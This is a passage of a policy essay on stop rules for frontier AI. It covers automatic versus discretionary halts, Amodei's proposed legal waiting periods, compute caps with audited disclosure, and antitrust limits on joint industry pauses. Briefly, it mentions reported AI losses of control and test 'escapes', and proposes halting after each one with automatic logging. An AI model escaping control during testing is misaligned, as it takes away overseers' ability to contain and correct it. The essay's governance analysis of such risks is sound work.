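If all three hold, an automatic rule will stop some dangerous systems that a discretionary rule would let through.

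The point about pressure is the most convincing, because a company has the most to lose from a halt when it has just built a valuable model. But committing early helps only if the company can't take the commitment back. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it ever had to act on it, so such a commitment needs an outsider who can enforce it.

A fixed limit reduces rationalising, but some of it moves to the measurement. People who can't argue about whether 10% is too high can still argue about which cases count. The hospital counts a miss only if someone later discovers that the patient was ill. Suppose 200 patients have the disease, the model misses 24 and the hospital later finds only half of those. It records 12 misses out of 188 known cases, or 6.4%, so a model with a true miss rate of 12% appears to be well within the limit. This can happen without anyone lying if the hospital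 is slow to follow up the patients whom the model cleared.

Outside checking depends on access to the evidence. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress and some of the evidence behind it, but the public can't see the majority of what METR found most informative. Having one outsider verify a number is better than having none, but the public still has to trust that outsider.

The main objections concern what happens when the rule works as written. False alarms are the easiest to deal with, because they do less harm when the halt is short, so a rule with short halts can set tighter limits. A stock exchange can tolerate false alarms when trading stops for 15 minutes. A hospital could likewise suspend a model for two days while specialists review the missed cases, but would be foolish to scrap it after one bad month.

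Stopping a useful service can also hurt people. If doctors working without the model would miss 20% of cases, switching off a faulty model that misses 12% would raise the number of missed cases from 24 to 40 a month. A sensible rule would therefore compare the model with whatever would replace it, and the hospital would need a backup ready before the halt.

These answers work for the hospital but only partly for frontier models, because the models' worst harms are too rare to count. A rule could instead count warning signs, such as the losses of control that OpenAI reported to California's investigators. It could halt a test after every escape until someone had found and fixed the cause. This wouldn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but it would give staff a reason not to report escapes, so the rule would need automatic logging and an outside check.

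The remaining objection is that a company that halts alone gives its rivals an advantage. Choosing a different number cannot solve this, because the problem is which companies have to follow the rule.

### Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit

Amodei wants Congress to apply the limits to every company at or near the frontier. In June 2026 he had called for mandatory testing of models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay goes further. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five principles:

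- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
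- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security hadn't kept up.

The thresholds come closest to a full stop rule, but Amodei describes the essay as an early outline, and the thresholds would have all the measurement problems above. The power to block a model after testing is more practical. It would resemble California's power over driverless cars, with an official making the decision.

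The waiting period is the most original part. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Its advantage is that it sets a limit on time, which anyone can measure, rather than on danger. To start the wait, the agency would only have to decide that a model had "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones, without showing that it was unsafe. The quoted phrase still needs a definition.

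A legal wait of this length could matter. It would add 360 to 540 days over six generations of models, calculated by the method Häggström applied to Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. This is an upper limit because the calculation assumes no progress during the waits, when researchers could continue working with older models.

The objection about rivals also applies internationally. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, according to Parekh. If Chinese developers didn't wait, and each 90-day wait delayed the Americans by the full 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead. To address this, Amodei would combine the speed limit with tighter export controls and seek coordination with China.

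Someone also has to check that companies obey a speed limit. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could evade nearly any such rule by doing the forbidden research on computers that nobody monitors. He proposes that companies report how they use all their computing power and that independent auditors verify the reports.

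With such reports, a regulator could limit the computing power itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. On the proposal's website, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic auditing method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

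A cap on computing hours is the most promising numerical limit proposed so far, because an auditor can count them. But it slows development without stopping it, and it doesn't depend on whether a particular model is dangerous. Companies would also have a strong incentive to label capabilities research as safety research.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks slowing down is more sensible than a pause, which might end with AI development resuming in a worse position. He complains that nobody has yet agreed on what slowing down means, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed mechanism if experts don't develop a better one first.

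Amodei doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that federal law should mainly be a floor that states could build on, and that companies should remain liable if they fail to take reasonable care. This would reduce the risk that a company treats a numerical limit as permission to do anything below it.

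### Why companies can't simply agree to stop

If no company wants to stop alone, the companies could agree to stop together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to produce less as illegal without asking whether they had a good reason.

Safety isn't a reliable defence either. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers couldn't defend their agreement by arguing that competition was dangerous. A joint halt to AI development would face much the same objection.

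Subscribers have already made this argument in court. On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement that reduces the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

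The suit's weak point is proving that there was an agreement. The plaintiffs have to show that the companies committed to a common plan, and public replies to an essay are poor evidence of that. As reported, nobody named a speed, a date or a limit. Companies are also free to slow down separately, even if each hopes the others will follow.

A real numerical stop rule would be much easier to challenge under antitrust law. If four developers signed a document promising to halt training at a particular score, plaintiffs would have written proof of an agreement. The features that make a stop rule credible, such as a precise limit and a way to check that everyone obeys it, are also what lawyers look for when trying to prove a cartel.

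Amodei anticipated the problem in the September essay, where he asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. They may both be right, since sharing test methods or security advice carries much less legal risk for companies than agreeing on how fast to develop their products.

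The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Antitrust law generally protects such requests, and a company that halts because a federal statute requires it hasn't conspired with anyone. A limit that Congress set for every developer would therefore avoid the antitrust problem and, within the United States, remove the advantage of ignoring the limit.
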